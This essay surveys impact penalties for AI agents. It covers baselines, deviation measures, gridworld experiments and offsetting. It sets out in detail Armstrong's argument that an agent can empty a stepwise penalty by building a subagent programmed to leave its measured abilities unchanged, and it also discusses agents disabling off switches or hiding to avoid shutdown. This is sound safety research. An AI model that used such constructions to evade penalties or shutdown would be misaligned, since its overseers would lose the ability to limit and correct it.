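# Whether impact penalties for AI agents must recognise subagents or only the starting state

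## What an impact penalty has to compute

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward to discourage large changes to the world. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the designer writes a reward function to score what the agent does, and the agent learns whatever behaviour scores highest. Reward functions leave things out, so a robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking vases on the way. Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect, and several impact penalties prevent it in small simulated worlds. In early 2020 an argument began over what happens to these penalties when the agent can build a second agent to act in its place.

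Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why trying to write the missing items into the reward goes badly. They split a reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task, but the other part has to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. Penalising change in general is a rough substitute. It assumes people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a careless disturbance will more often hurt than help.

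In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered a more drastic case, in which a very powerful AI with an innocuous goal, such as filtering spam, could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They hoped that an AI that left the world roughly as it found it would be safe even with a badly chosen goal.

### The penalised reward

Most of the later work uses the notation of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018), which describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1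 that arrives after k steps is worth γᵏ now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One available action is the noop, or doing nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

The designer then gives the agent, in place of r alone, the penalised reward

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The state s′ is the baseline, which the penalty compares with the current state. The function d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the two states into a number. The factor β sets how much that number weighs against the task.

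Krakovna and colleagues use two household examples to show what this balance should achieve. In one, the agent has to get from A to B quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but the agent can reach B without breaking the vase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either breakage produces a deviation of 0.5 and is penalised once, that the delay from walking round the vase reduces the reward by 2, and that the omelette gives a reward of 50. The agent then gains by breaking the vase only if 0.5β is less than 2, and by breaking the eggs as long as 0.5β is less than 50. Any β between 4 and 100 therefore gives the intended behaviour in both cases. A flat rule against making the starting state unreachable could not do this, because it would forbid the omelette however large the reward.

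Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 in each environment and keeping the one that did best on a hidden score, which reflected what the designer really wanted. Outside toy environments, a designer rarely has such a score to tune β against.

The same form recurs across the literature in different notation. Armstrong and Levinstein subtract μ times a penalty from a goal u. They say u should have an upper bound, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes side-effect methods this way, with a penalty for departing from a baseline state or trajectory, often the one in which the agent takes no action.

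### Two design choices

The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and Krakovna and colleagues trace different faults to each. The baseline determines which changes count as caused by the agent, and three are common. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent was deployed. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since deployment. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had skipped only its last action.

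An obvious way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x, R(x; y), is the expected value of γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under the policy best suited to reaching y, and γᵣ is a separate discount factor. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching y. But a penalty of 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ) stays at its maximum of 1 once the agent does something irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

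Relative reachability avoids this by counting every state, and not only the baseline:

d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. The measure is the average loss of reachability, with gains counting as zero. Suppose γᵣ is 1 and the world consists of two vases, each whole or broken, which makes four states. From the baseline, where both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so the measure is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the measure is 3/4, or 0.75. The simpler measure is 1 in both cases.

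Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a gridworld, a simulated world of a few squares, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down was quicker but left it permanently stuck in a corner. The agent did this under the simpler measure, whichever baseline they used, but under relative reachability it took a longer route that kept the push reversible.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put goals where relative reachability has states. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, their measure is

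d_AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|ℛ|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

The set ℛ contains auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions used only to measure impact. Vᵣ(s) is the attainable utility of r in state s, which is the discounted total of r that the agent would collect from s onwards if it dropped its task and pursued r optimally. Turner and colleagues wrote the penalty for an action a as the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)| over the auxiliary rewards, where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking a now and pursuing reward i optimally afterwards. This penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline. They divide the sum by the total of the Qᵢ(s, noop) so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.

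The penalty is meant to work even if the designer doesn't know the correct reward, because an action that changes the agent's ability to pursue one goal often changes its ability to pursue others. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the correct one. Turner and colleagues tested this in gridworlds with randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, and five were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects. I expect the correlation to be weaker in a richer world, where there might be something important that none of the five random goals depends on.

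Both measures are cases of what Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d_VD(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

The sum runs over sources of value, x, which are states for relative reachability and auxiliary rewards for attainable utility. Each has a weight wₓ, and f converts a difference in value into a penalty. Relative reachability normally uses the truncated difference, max(difference, 0), and attainable utility normally uses the absolute difference, but either measure can use either function.

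Suppose the only auxiliary reward gives 1 the first time the agent presses a button, the discount factor is 0.9, and in the baseline the agent stands three steps from the button. Its attainable utility there is 0.9³, or 0.729. One step closer, it is 0.81. If f is the absolute difference, the penalty for this gain in ability is 0.081, and if f is the truncated difference, there is no penalty. One step further away than the baseline, the attainable utility is about 0.656, and both functions give a penalty of about 0.073.

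Turner and colleagues justify penalising gains with the example of an agent that will be shut off permanently unless it interferes. If the agent hides from its designers, it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled its off switch under the truncated versions of both measures but not under the absolute versions. They also note that penalising gains hinders desirable changes.

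Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a measure called twenty billion questions. The designer picks an enormous and varied list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty grows with the difference between what one should expect those facts to be if the AI runs and if it never runs. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without affecting some of those facts. The measure uses neither reachability nor attainable utility.

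### What the designer must supply

The designer must supply a model of the environment before any of these formulas can be computed. With either inaction baseline, s′ is usually a state that never occurs, so the model has to predict it. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect simulator for this purpose.

Delayed effects make the demand heavier. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and a comparison at that moment shows little. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, the predicted sequence of states if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The penalty compares the rollout from the current state with the rollout from the baseline, and the broken vase appears in only one of them. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value Vₓ with a discounted average along the rollout,

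RVₓ(sₜ) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(state after k noops from sₜ)

so that a breakage ten steps ahead still counts, though for less than one that happens at once.

Turner and colleagues give an example of how much a one-step comparison can understate an action's impact. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it at the next step. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. The model-free version of their method failed the off-switch test, as this example would suggest.

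The designer also needs a noop that does no harm. A cleaning robot can stand still, but Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing while driving a car on a highway probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee on the seats if the baseline always contains a crash. A better default, such as following the road, would fix this case, but nobody has a general method for writing one that suits every task.

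The last requirement is a way to compare states, and each measure needs different inputs for this. Exact relative reachability needs the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues concede is infeasible to compute beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility needs a set of auxiliary rewards, and twenty billion questions needs its list of facts. All of them need a description of the world at the right level of detail. Any action rearranges some air molecules and, given time, changes the weather, so a description that is too fine makes everything the agent does look like a large impact. Lindner and colleagues argue that choosing the right level of detail is not enough, because the size of a change does not reveal whether the change is bad, and that the designer will also have to include some notion of value.

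### Where a reference to the agent can enter

The list of requirements contains no description of other agents, but the formulas refer repeatedly to the agent that receives the penalty. Armstrong's February 2020 post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* distinguishes indexical penalties, whose definitions refer to one particular agent (for example, to what that agent could achieve), from non-indexical penalties, which depend on what happens in the world, whoever causes it. The reference to the agent can enter through the auxiliary reward, the value function or the baseline, and it is easy to remove it from one and overlook the others.

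Suppose the button example includes a second robot. The robot's presses count towards the auxiliary reward if the condition is "anyone presses the button", but not if it is "the agent presses the button".

The value function depends on what the agent itself can bring about, even when the reward pays for anyone's press. Suppose the robot is one step from the button, but its fixed program takes it straight past. The agent is three steps away and cannot redirect the robot. Attainable utility is what the agent could secure by pursuing the reward, and the best it can do is walk over and press the button itself, so the value is still 0.729. If the robot obeyed a shouted order, the value would be 0.9 under the same reward.

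Both inaction baselines describe what would have happened if this agent had done nothing, either over its whole deployment or for one step. The starting-state baseline refers to the agent only to determine which moment counts as the start.

| Measure | Auxiliary reward | Value function | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility | Depends on the wording: "the agent presses" or "anyone presses" | Refers to the agent: what it could collect | Refers to the agent's inaction, unless the designer uses the starting state |
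| Relative reachability | Refers to the agent only if the description of a state includes it | Refers to the agent: which states it could reach | As for attainable utility |
| Twenty billion questions | No auxiliary reward; the listed facts should leave the AI itself out | None: the measure uses expected facts, not abilities | Refers to the AI: the world in which it never runs |

Armstrong calls twenty billion questions non-indexical despite the last entry in its row. His label describes how the measure compares two states. The baseline's reference to the AI is also fairly harmless, since nothing the AI does after it starts running can change what would have happened without it. A stepwise baseline, by contrast, changes with every action the agent takes.

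Attainable utility is uncontroversially about one agent's abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about harm to the recipient of an AI's care, sets the method aside for roughly this reason: the futures it protects are "the agent's own options".

### Subagents

A subagent is a system that the agent builds or starts and that then pursues the agent's goal on its own. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), written well before the 2020 exchange, Armstrong observed that an AI ordered to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles could use those cycles to make a subagent with the same aim and no limit. He also found subagents very hard to define, since a corporation, an employee, or scattered pieces of code that occasionally communicate might each qualify.

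As Armstrong explains in the discussion of *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a subagent can have exactly the same goal as its maker, impact penalty included, but the penalty term still measures the maker's impact. The subagent then has to keep the maker's penalty low, but its own growing abilities need not count towards that penalty.

Krakovna suggested an auxiliary reward for being in any state other than the one that preceded the subagent, so that building a subagent would be penalised. In his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that this requires identifying what a subagent is in general, a problem he suspects has no solution. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to identify the starting state reliably and doesn't need to tell the other states apart.

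## Three baselines and the roles of the starting state

Krakovna's reply depends on what "the starting state" means, and impact penalties use that state for more than one purpose. Two of the uses come from the choice of baseline. If s₀ is the state of the world when the agent was deployed, the three baselines at time t are:

- starting state: s′ₜ = s₀
- inaction: s′ₜ = the state that t noops from s₀ would lead to
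- stepwise inaction: s′ₜ = the state that one noop from sₜ₋₁ would lead to

If the world is partly random, both inaction baselines are probability distributions over states. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, a review of these penalties, that the inaction baseline requires a counterfactual about the past, whereas the stepwise baseline only requires predicting what follows from the present.

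### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built a small world to show a problem with the starting-state baseline. In the Sushi world, a dish moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The designer wants it to leave the dish alone.

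Suppose the world has only two states, one in which the human has eaten the dish and one in which the dish is still there. The deviation measure is relative reachability with γᵣ equal to 1. Both states are reachable at the start, but only one is reachable after the meal, so the measure is 1/2 at every later step, even though the agent had nothing to do with it. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, both states remain reachable and the measure is 0. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. Neither inaction baseline encourages it, because the human eats the dish in those baselines too.

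The inaction baseline has a different fault, which the Vase world shows. A vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. Suppose again that there are two states, whole and broken, and that f is the absolute difference. After the rescue the agent can reach both states, while from the baseline it could reach only the broken one, so the measure is 1/2 for as long as the vase survives. If β is 2 and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase off the belt adds a total penalty of 15. The agent does better by offsetting, which here means collecting the 50, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, after which the penalty is 0.

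With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the rescue only once, at the same step as it collects the reward. One step later, the baseline also has the vase off the belt, so leaving it there adds no further penalty.

### The gridworld experiments

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested each of the three baselines with relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, which is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). For the measures that use f, they tried both the truncated and the absolute difference. They also set γᵣ to 0.99 and to 1, but left out undiscounted attainable utility because it had trouble converging.

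The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state. They explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then ran for another 1,000 without exploring. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

| World and deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
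|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | Leaves dish | Leaves dish | Leaves dish |
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | Interferes | Leaves dish | Leaves dish |
| Vase: unreachability or relative reachability, discounted | Saves vase | Offsets | Saves vase |
| Vase: unreachability or truncated relative reachability, undiscounted | Saves vase | Saves vase | Saves vase |
| Vase: absolute relative reachability, undiscounted | Saves vase | Offsets | Saves vase |
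| Vase: absolute attainable utility | Saves vase | Offsets | Saves vase |
| Vase: truncated attainable utility | Saves vase | Sometimes offsets | Saves vase |
| Box: unreachability | Box stuck in corner | Box stuck in corner | Box stuck in corner |
| Box: relative reachability, attainable utility | Box still movable | Box still movable | Box still movable |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, so these two worlds mainly test whether a penalty makes behaviour worse. The Box world, where an agent with no penalty scored 0, tests whether a penalty improves behaviour. In that world, the result depended only on the deviation measure, whichever baseline was used.

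The Vase results depend on both choices. If γᵣ is 1 and f is truncated, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty because the agent could still put it back, so there is nothing to offset. With discounting, a rescued vase is a few steps away from being broken, while the vase in the baseline is already broken. Rescuing the vase therefore slightly reduces the agent's access to the broken states, which is enough to bring offsetting back.

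Unreachability passes the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline only by accident. Whatever the agent does, it cannot restore the original arrangement of itself and the dish, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect how the agent treats the dish. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarising the results, says the measure passes "arguably, for the wrong reason". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld.

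In another test world, the agent could disable its off switch, but it left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think this is because disabling the switch is irreversible. They had no results for the stepwise baseline in this world because their implementation of rollouts assumed a deterministic world. Turner and colleagues separately ran a similar comparison. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that the two sets of results largely agreed, but differed on the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world.

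Later work has tended to adopt a baseline without testing it against the others. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and justifies it with the familiar arguments about interference and repeated penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility by changing the scoring functions and the penalty's weight, which it adjusts while the agent runs. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared baselines directly, so the experimental evidence for the stepwise baseline still comes from these small worlds.

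### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline performed best in these experiments, but on its own it misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the fall is already part of the baseline by the time the vase breaks.

Inaction rollouts are meant to penalise the breakage when the agent lets go of the vase, though the penalty shrinks quickly with the delay. For example, a source of value Vₓ might be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards. If the vase would otherwise stay whole for ever, and the agent's action will break it k steps later, the discounted average along the rollout falls from 1 to 1 − γᵏ, a loss of γᵏ. With γ at 0.9, the loss is 0.81 if the vase breaks after two steps, about 0.35 after ten, and less than 0.0001 after a hundred. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler to compute but misses anything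 that happens after that step.

A longer horizon doesn't solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes extra effort and doesn't cancel the first penalty. If f is the absolute difference, closing the door even adds a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would have broken by default. Armstrong's argument about subagents relies on the same feature of the stepwise baseline, that the comparison leaves out earlier actions.

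The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but one the designer wants. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline over the stepwise one in 2020, reversing the preference in their earlier paper.

They proposed using the task reward to deal with the bad kind of offsetting. Instead of giving a reward of 50 when the agent rescues the vase, the designer could give 1 for every step on which the vase is whole. In the two-state version of the Vase world, keeping the vase then earns 1 per step and incurs a penalty of β/2, so the agent has no reason to put it back as long as β is below 2. They argue that it is reasonable to expect a designer to specify which effects belong to the task, since that is part of specifying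 what the agent should do.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore other damage in the states that give that reward. Many tasks also have no finished state and give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being shut down. This last objection seems the most serious, because the penalty was partly meant to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. They suggest a causal model of the task, so that the agent may undo the side effects of reaching its goal but not the consequences of having reached it.

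Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic world, an auxiliary reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable never gives an agent an incentive to interfere if it uses the inaction baseline. In such a world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They define an incentive to interfere as the existence of a policy that earns more than the baseline policy, for example always doing nothing, when the task reward is zero. In the Sushi world, their agent interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. When a neural network estimated the values, it interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

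The proof does not extend to worlds with random events. Suppose a human walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when that happens, and should not break the vase the other nine times. A baseline that averages over all ten cannot give both results. The baseline would instead have to use the same random events as the real world, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange that outside a simulator.

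### Doing nothing on a winding road

Both inaction baselines require the designer to know what counts as doing nothing. In the gridworlds, it means staying put. But Krakovna told AXRP that doing nothing is "not so well defined" in the real world, and that this may be an obstacle to using the method there.

Driving is the standard hard case. Suppose the agent is steering round a bend, γ is 0.9, and a source of value is 1 while the car is intact. If the agent does nothing now, the car will leave the road one step later. If it turns the wheel now and does nothing afterwards, the car will leave the road three steps later. The rollout values are 0.1 and 0.271. If f is the absolute difference, the penalty for turning the wheel is 0.171β, and the agent receives a similar penalty at each later bend. Competent driving therefore counts as a long series of large impacts, although each one consists of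 avoiding a crash that nobody expected.

The truncated difference removes this penalty, because staying on the road longer is a gain. It does not help with the spilled coffee that Krakovna and colleagues worried about. In the baseline, the seats stay clean for only one step before the crash, so the penalty for ruining them is 0.1. It would be 1 if the default were a car that stayed on the road.

Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that takes a sequence of actions and is dangerous to interrupt. Lindner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the rollout, which assumes that the agent does nothing after each action. The agent can therefore consider a jump but cannot account for its own landing. They suggest following the agent's action with its current policy instead, while keeping inaction for the baseline. In the driving example, the car would then stay on the road after the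 turn, but the car in the baseline would still crash. The penalty for spilling coffee would therefore still be only 0.1, and under the absolute difference the penalty for turning the wheel would rise from 0.171β to 0.9β. The penalty would also depend on a policy that changes as the agent learns.

Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Their view works well for the human eating sushi, but less well for a car whose passengers are relying on the agent to steer, because doing nothing is no longer neutral once people depend on the agent.

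A default of handing control back to a person would suit such cases better. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes such a proposal by Kosoy, for agents that can pass any decision to a human. Its baseline is how well the agent would perform if it always passed decisions to the human. This baseline measures performance, so it would need adapting to measure impact. In the winding road example, the human would also have to be awake to take control.

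### Three uses of the starting state

With the starting-state baseline, the penalty compares the present with s₀. The designer needs a description of s₀ good enough to calculate what the agent could have reached or achieved from there. That description never needs updating, but the agent is therefore penalised for everything anyone has changed since.

The inaction baseline starts from s₀. The penalty compares the present state with the state the world would have reached t steps after s₀ without the agent's actions, which may be very different from s₀. The designer therefore needs a model that can simulate the world without the agent, and a record of how much time has passed. The stepwise baseline needs neither s₀ nor the record, since it always starts from the previous state.

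An auxiliary reward can also refer to the starting state, whatever the baseline. The agent might receive it for being in s₀, or for being in any other state. To compute such a reward, the designer needs a yes-or-no test of whether the world is now in s₀. Krakovna's proposal against subagents uses the starting state in this way, and it could be combined with a stepwise baseline that makes no other reference to s₀. The "start" in her proposal is the state just before the subagent exists, which is the same as the state at deployment only if building the subagent is the first thing the agent does.

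Relative reachability already contains a term of this kind, because s₀ is one of the states in its sum. But in a world of a thousand states, losing all access to s₀ adds only 0.001 to the measure. An auxiliary reward could instead depend only on whether the agent can return to s₀. Krakovna and colleagues tested such a reward in a world where the agent had to collect coins among movable boxes. Collecting a coin made s₀ permanently unreachable, so the agent lost the reward whatever else it did, and the reward could no longer influence its behavior. The agent pushed boxes into irretrievable positions as often as an agent with no auxiliary reward, twice per episode with two coins and three times with three.

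### Systems without episodes

In a gridworld, the starting state is clear because the experimenter resets the environment after each episode. For a system that runs for months in an office or a power station, the only clear starting state is the one in which it was first switched on. Lindner and colleagues note that even this state can be a bad choice. If the agent takes over a car that is already moving, doing nothing from s₀ leads to a crash under the ordinary inaction baseline too.

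An inaction baseline that starts from the first day also drifts further from the actual world over time. Suppose an agent helped to build a footbridge a year ago. The baseline contains no bridge, so the agent has an incentive to take it down, even though hundreds of people may now walk to work across it. Naiff and Goel argue that long-term offsetting is more dangerous than short-term offsetting because other people will have made decisions that rely on the change.

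They describe a compromise, in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. Within that window the baseline works like the inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door on its way to the shop. The penalty misses effects that appear after the window, and the agent may still undo things it shouldn't during the window. Alternatively, the designer could restart the baseline each time the agent completes a task and collects its reward. A rescued vase would then be safe, because the new baseline would start with the vase off the belt. In both cases the designer chooses where the baseline starts, and that choice determines which of the agent's past actions still count.

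Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the noop. Their AI switches on only if a signal gets through a wire that passes through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The penalty compares probabilities given X with probabilities given not-X, in which case the AI never runs. The designers can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, provided it isn't zero, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is.

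This differs slightly from the inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing can still affect its surroundings by being present. People might walk round a motionless robot, or wait for it to answer. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline contains no such robot. To keep the AI's mere presence from having an effect, they suggest sealing it off so that people cannot see whether it is running.

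Armstrong and Levinstein also raise a difficulty with their own proposal. If the signal fails, the designers will probably notice and try again. The world given not-X would then contain almost the same AI, started a few minutes late, so the worlds given X and not-X might differ little even if the AI did something drastic. They think the designer could make the AI disregard later attempts to switch it on, but they leave the details for other work. The designer would still have to specify which later systems count as another attempt at the same AI.

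## How a subagent empties a stepwise penalty

Armstrong argues that an agent can avoid the whole penalty because the stepwise baseline leaves out earlier actions. The agent builds a subagent without incurring a penalty, then does nothing for ever while the subagent pursues the goal. The argument concerns formulas and toy worlds, and assumes that the agent maximises the penalised reward exactly.

### Once the subagent is running

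Suppose the agent's last action was the noop. The current state is then whatever follows a noop, and the stepwise baseline is by definition the same thing. In a deterministic world the two are one state, and every deviation measure gives zero for the difference between a state and itself:

aₜ₋₁ = noop ⇒ sₜ = s′ₜ ⇒ d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 0

The formula of Turner and colleagues gives the same answer, because |Qᵢ(s, noop) − Qᵢ(s, noop)| is zero for every auxiliary reward.

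The subagent's behaviour doesn't change the penalty, because the subagent is part of the agent's environment and does the same things in both the current state and the baseline. If it trades shares in Shanghai and moves the closing numbers a long way, they would have moved just as far had the agent skipped its last action, since that action was to do nothing. Armstrong points out in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that even the "twenty billion questions" measure therefore gives a penalty of zero if the designer uses a stepwise baseline. With the measure's original baseline, a world where the AI never runs, it counts the full effect of the trades.

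In a world with random events, some penalty can remain. If a lamp comes on half the time whatever the agent does, the baseline gives it a 0.5 chance of being on, while in the actual state it is either on or off. A measure that compares the two finds a difference of 0.5 even if the agent did nothing. Armstrong calls this a mix of an impact penalty and a measure of the environment's randomness. The remaining penalty hardly restrains the subagent, which could even reduce it by making the world more predictable. Turner and colleagues' formula compares two expected values, so its penalty stays at exactly zero.

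The agent can therefore incur a penalty only while it is building the subagent, and that penalty may be worth incurring even when it isn't small. Armstrong concedes that building a subagent never incurs a smaller penalty than doing nothing for ever, but a designer who wants a useful agent will set β low enough for it to do something. Building the subagent then only has to incur a smaller penalty than the other useful plans.

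Krakovna agreed that an agent could gain this way and gave the winding road as an example. With the earlier numbers for that road and the absolute difference, each turn of the wheel incurs a penalty of 0.171β. Suppose the agent could build a driver in one step. In the rollout after building it, the car stays on the road for ever, which is worth 1. In the baseline, the car crashes after one step, which is worth 0.1. The agent therefore incurs 0.9β once and nothing afterwards. If we ignore the discounting of later penalties, building the driver incurs a smaller total penalty than steering on any road with six or more bends.

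### Building it for free

Armstrong also argues that an agent can build a subagent without incurring any penalty. He supposes that the agent can do this in a single action, here called build, to separate the effect of having a subagent from the effects of making one. The penalty for that action depends on the difference between Q_R(s, build) and Q_R(s, noop) for each auxiliary reward R.

Q_R(s, build) assumes that the agent builds the subagent now and then drops its task to pursue R. The agent doesn't intend to do this, but it can program the subagent for that case. If the agent starts pursuing R on the next turn, the subagent dismantles itself. Otherwise it follows π_S, the policy the agent wants it to follow.

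Let s_b be the state after building and s_n the state after a noop, and suppose that neither action earns any auxiliary reward by itself. Then

Q_R(s, build) = γ · V_R(s_b)

Q_R(s, noop) = γ · V_R(s_n)

V_R(s_b) is defined on the assumption that the agent pursues R from s_b onwards. Under that assumption the subagent takes itself apart, and the agent can do exactly what it could have done if the subagent had never existed. So V_R(s_b) = V_R(s_n), which gives

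Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, noop)

and the penalty is zero for every R.

The derivation's one condition on π_S is that a subagent following it must not collect more of any auxiliary reward R than Q_R(s, noop), the amount the agent could collect without the subagent. Otherwise, the agent would pursue R best by leaving the subagent running, and V_R(s_b) would rise above V_R(s_n).

The subagent can remove the penalty without taking itself apart. Suppose Q_R(s, noop) is 0.5. A subagent that helped the agent pursue R and raised the value to 0.8 would produce a penalty of 0.3, and one that obstructed the agent and lowered the value to 0.1 would produce a penalty of 0.4. A subagent that helped just enough to leave the value at 0.5 would produce no penalty, and Armstrong thinks it would be surprising if no such policy existed between the two extremes. Several auxiliary rewards make this harder, but the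 agent can only switch to pursuing one of them at a time, so the subagent needs a suitable response to each and never has to balance them all at once.

In a simple world the subagent's program can be much cruder. In one gridworld from Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), the subagent does nothing for two turns, then does whatever the agent wants. If the agent set off for the auxiliary reward as soon as the subagent started, it would be on its way before the subagent could interfere, so the agent's attainable utility is the same as before.

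### The corridor with teleporters

*Appendix* describes how powerful such a subagent could become. The agent stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end, and the task reward is 1 when a robot stands on the button. Every three squares, an alcove contains a teleporter, set back alternately by one square or two. A robot that steps onto a teleporter can go anywhere in a single move from then on. This represents becoming very powerful, which the penalty is supposed to prevent.

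The only auxiliary reward is Ω for reaching a red button that the agent cannot walk to. When the agent is k moves from a teleporter, its best plan for reaching the button is to walk to the teleporter and then jump, so its attainable utility is Ωγᵏ⁺¹. The agent starts two moves from a teleporter. With Ω at 100, γ at 0.9 and β at 1, its attainable utility there is 72.9. Moving one step closer raises this to 81, for a penalty of 8.1, and moving one step further away lowers it to 65.61, for a penalty of 7.29. Either penalty outweighs a task reward of 1, so the agent zigzags down the corridor, always exactly two moves from a teleporter, and never gains the ability to jump, which is what the penalty is meant to ensure.

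Suppose the agent can build a subagent from nearby parts in 10 turns, while walking to the blue button takes 100. During the building, the agent stays two moves from a teleporter, and walking there itself is still its fastest way to the red button. Its attainable utility stays at 72.9, so the penalty is zero on every turn. Once the subagent is finished, the agent does nothing. The subagent reaches a teleporter in two moves and the blue button in a third. The reward arrives after 13 turns and is worth about 0.25, compared with less than 0.0001 if the agent walks. The agent gains from building a subagent whenever building is more than three turns faster than walking.

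In the discussion of the post, Armstrong explained that the agent earns the task reward when either robot is on the button. If the agent itself had to be on the button, the subagent could carry it there.

He also considers an agent that cannot keep doing nothing. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, the subagent can take the agent apart, with the agent's help. If it also counts losses, the subagent can first commit to going to the red button two turns after the agent asks. The agent never asks, but being able to ask keeps its attainable utility from falling.

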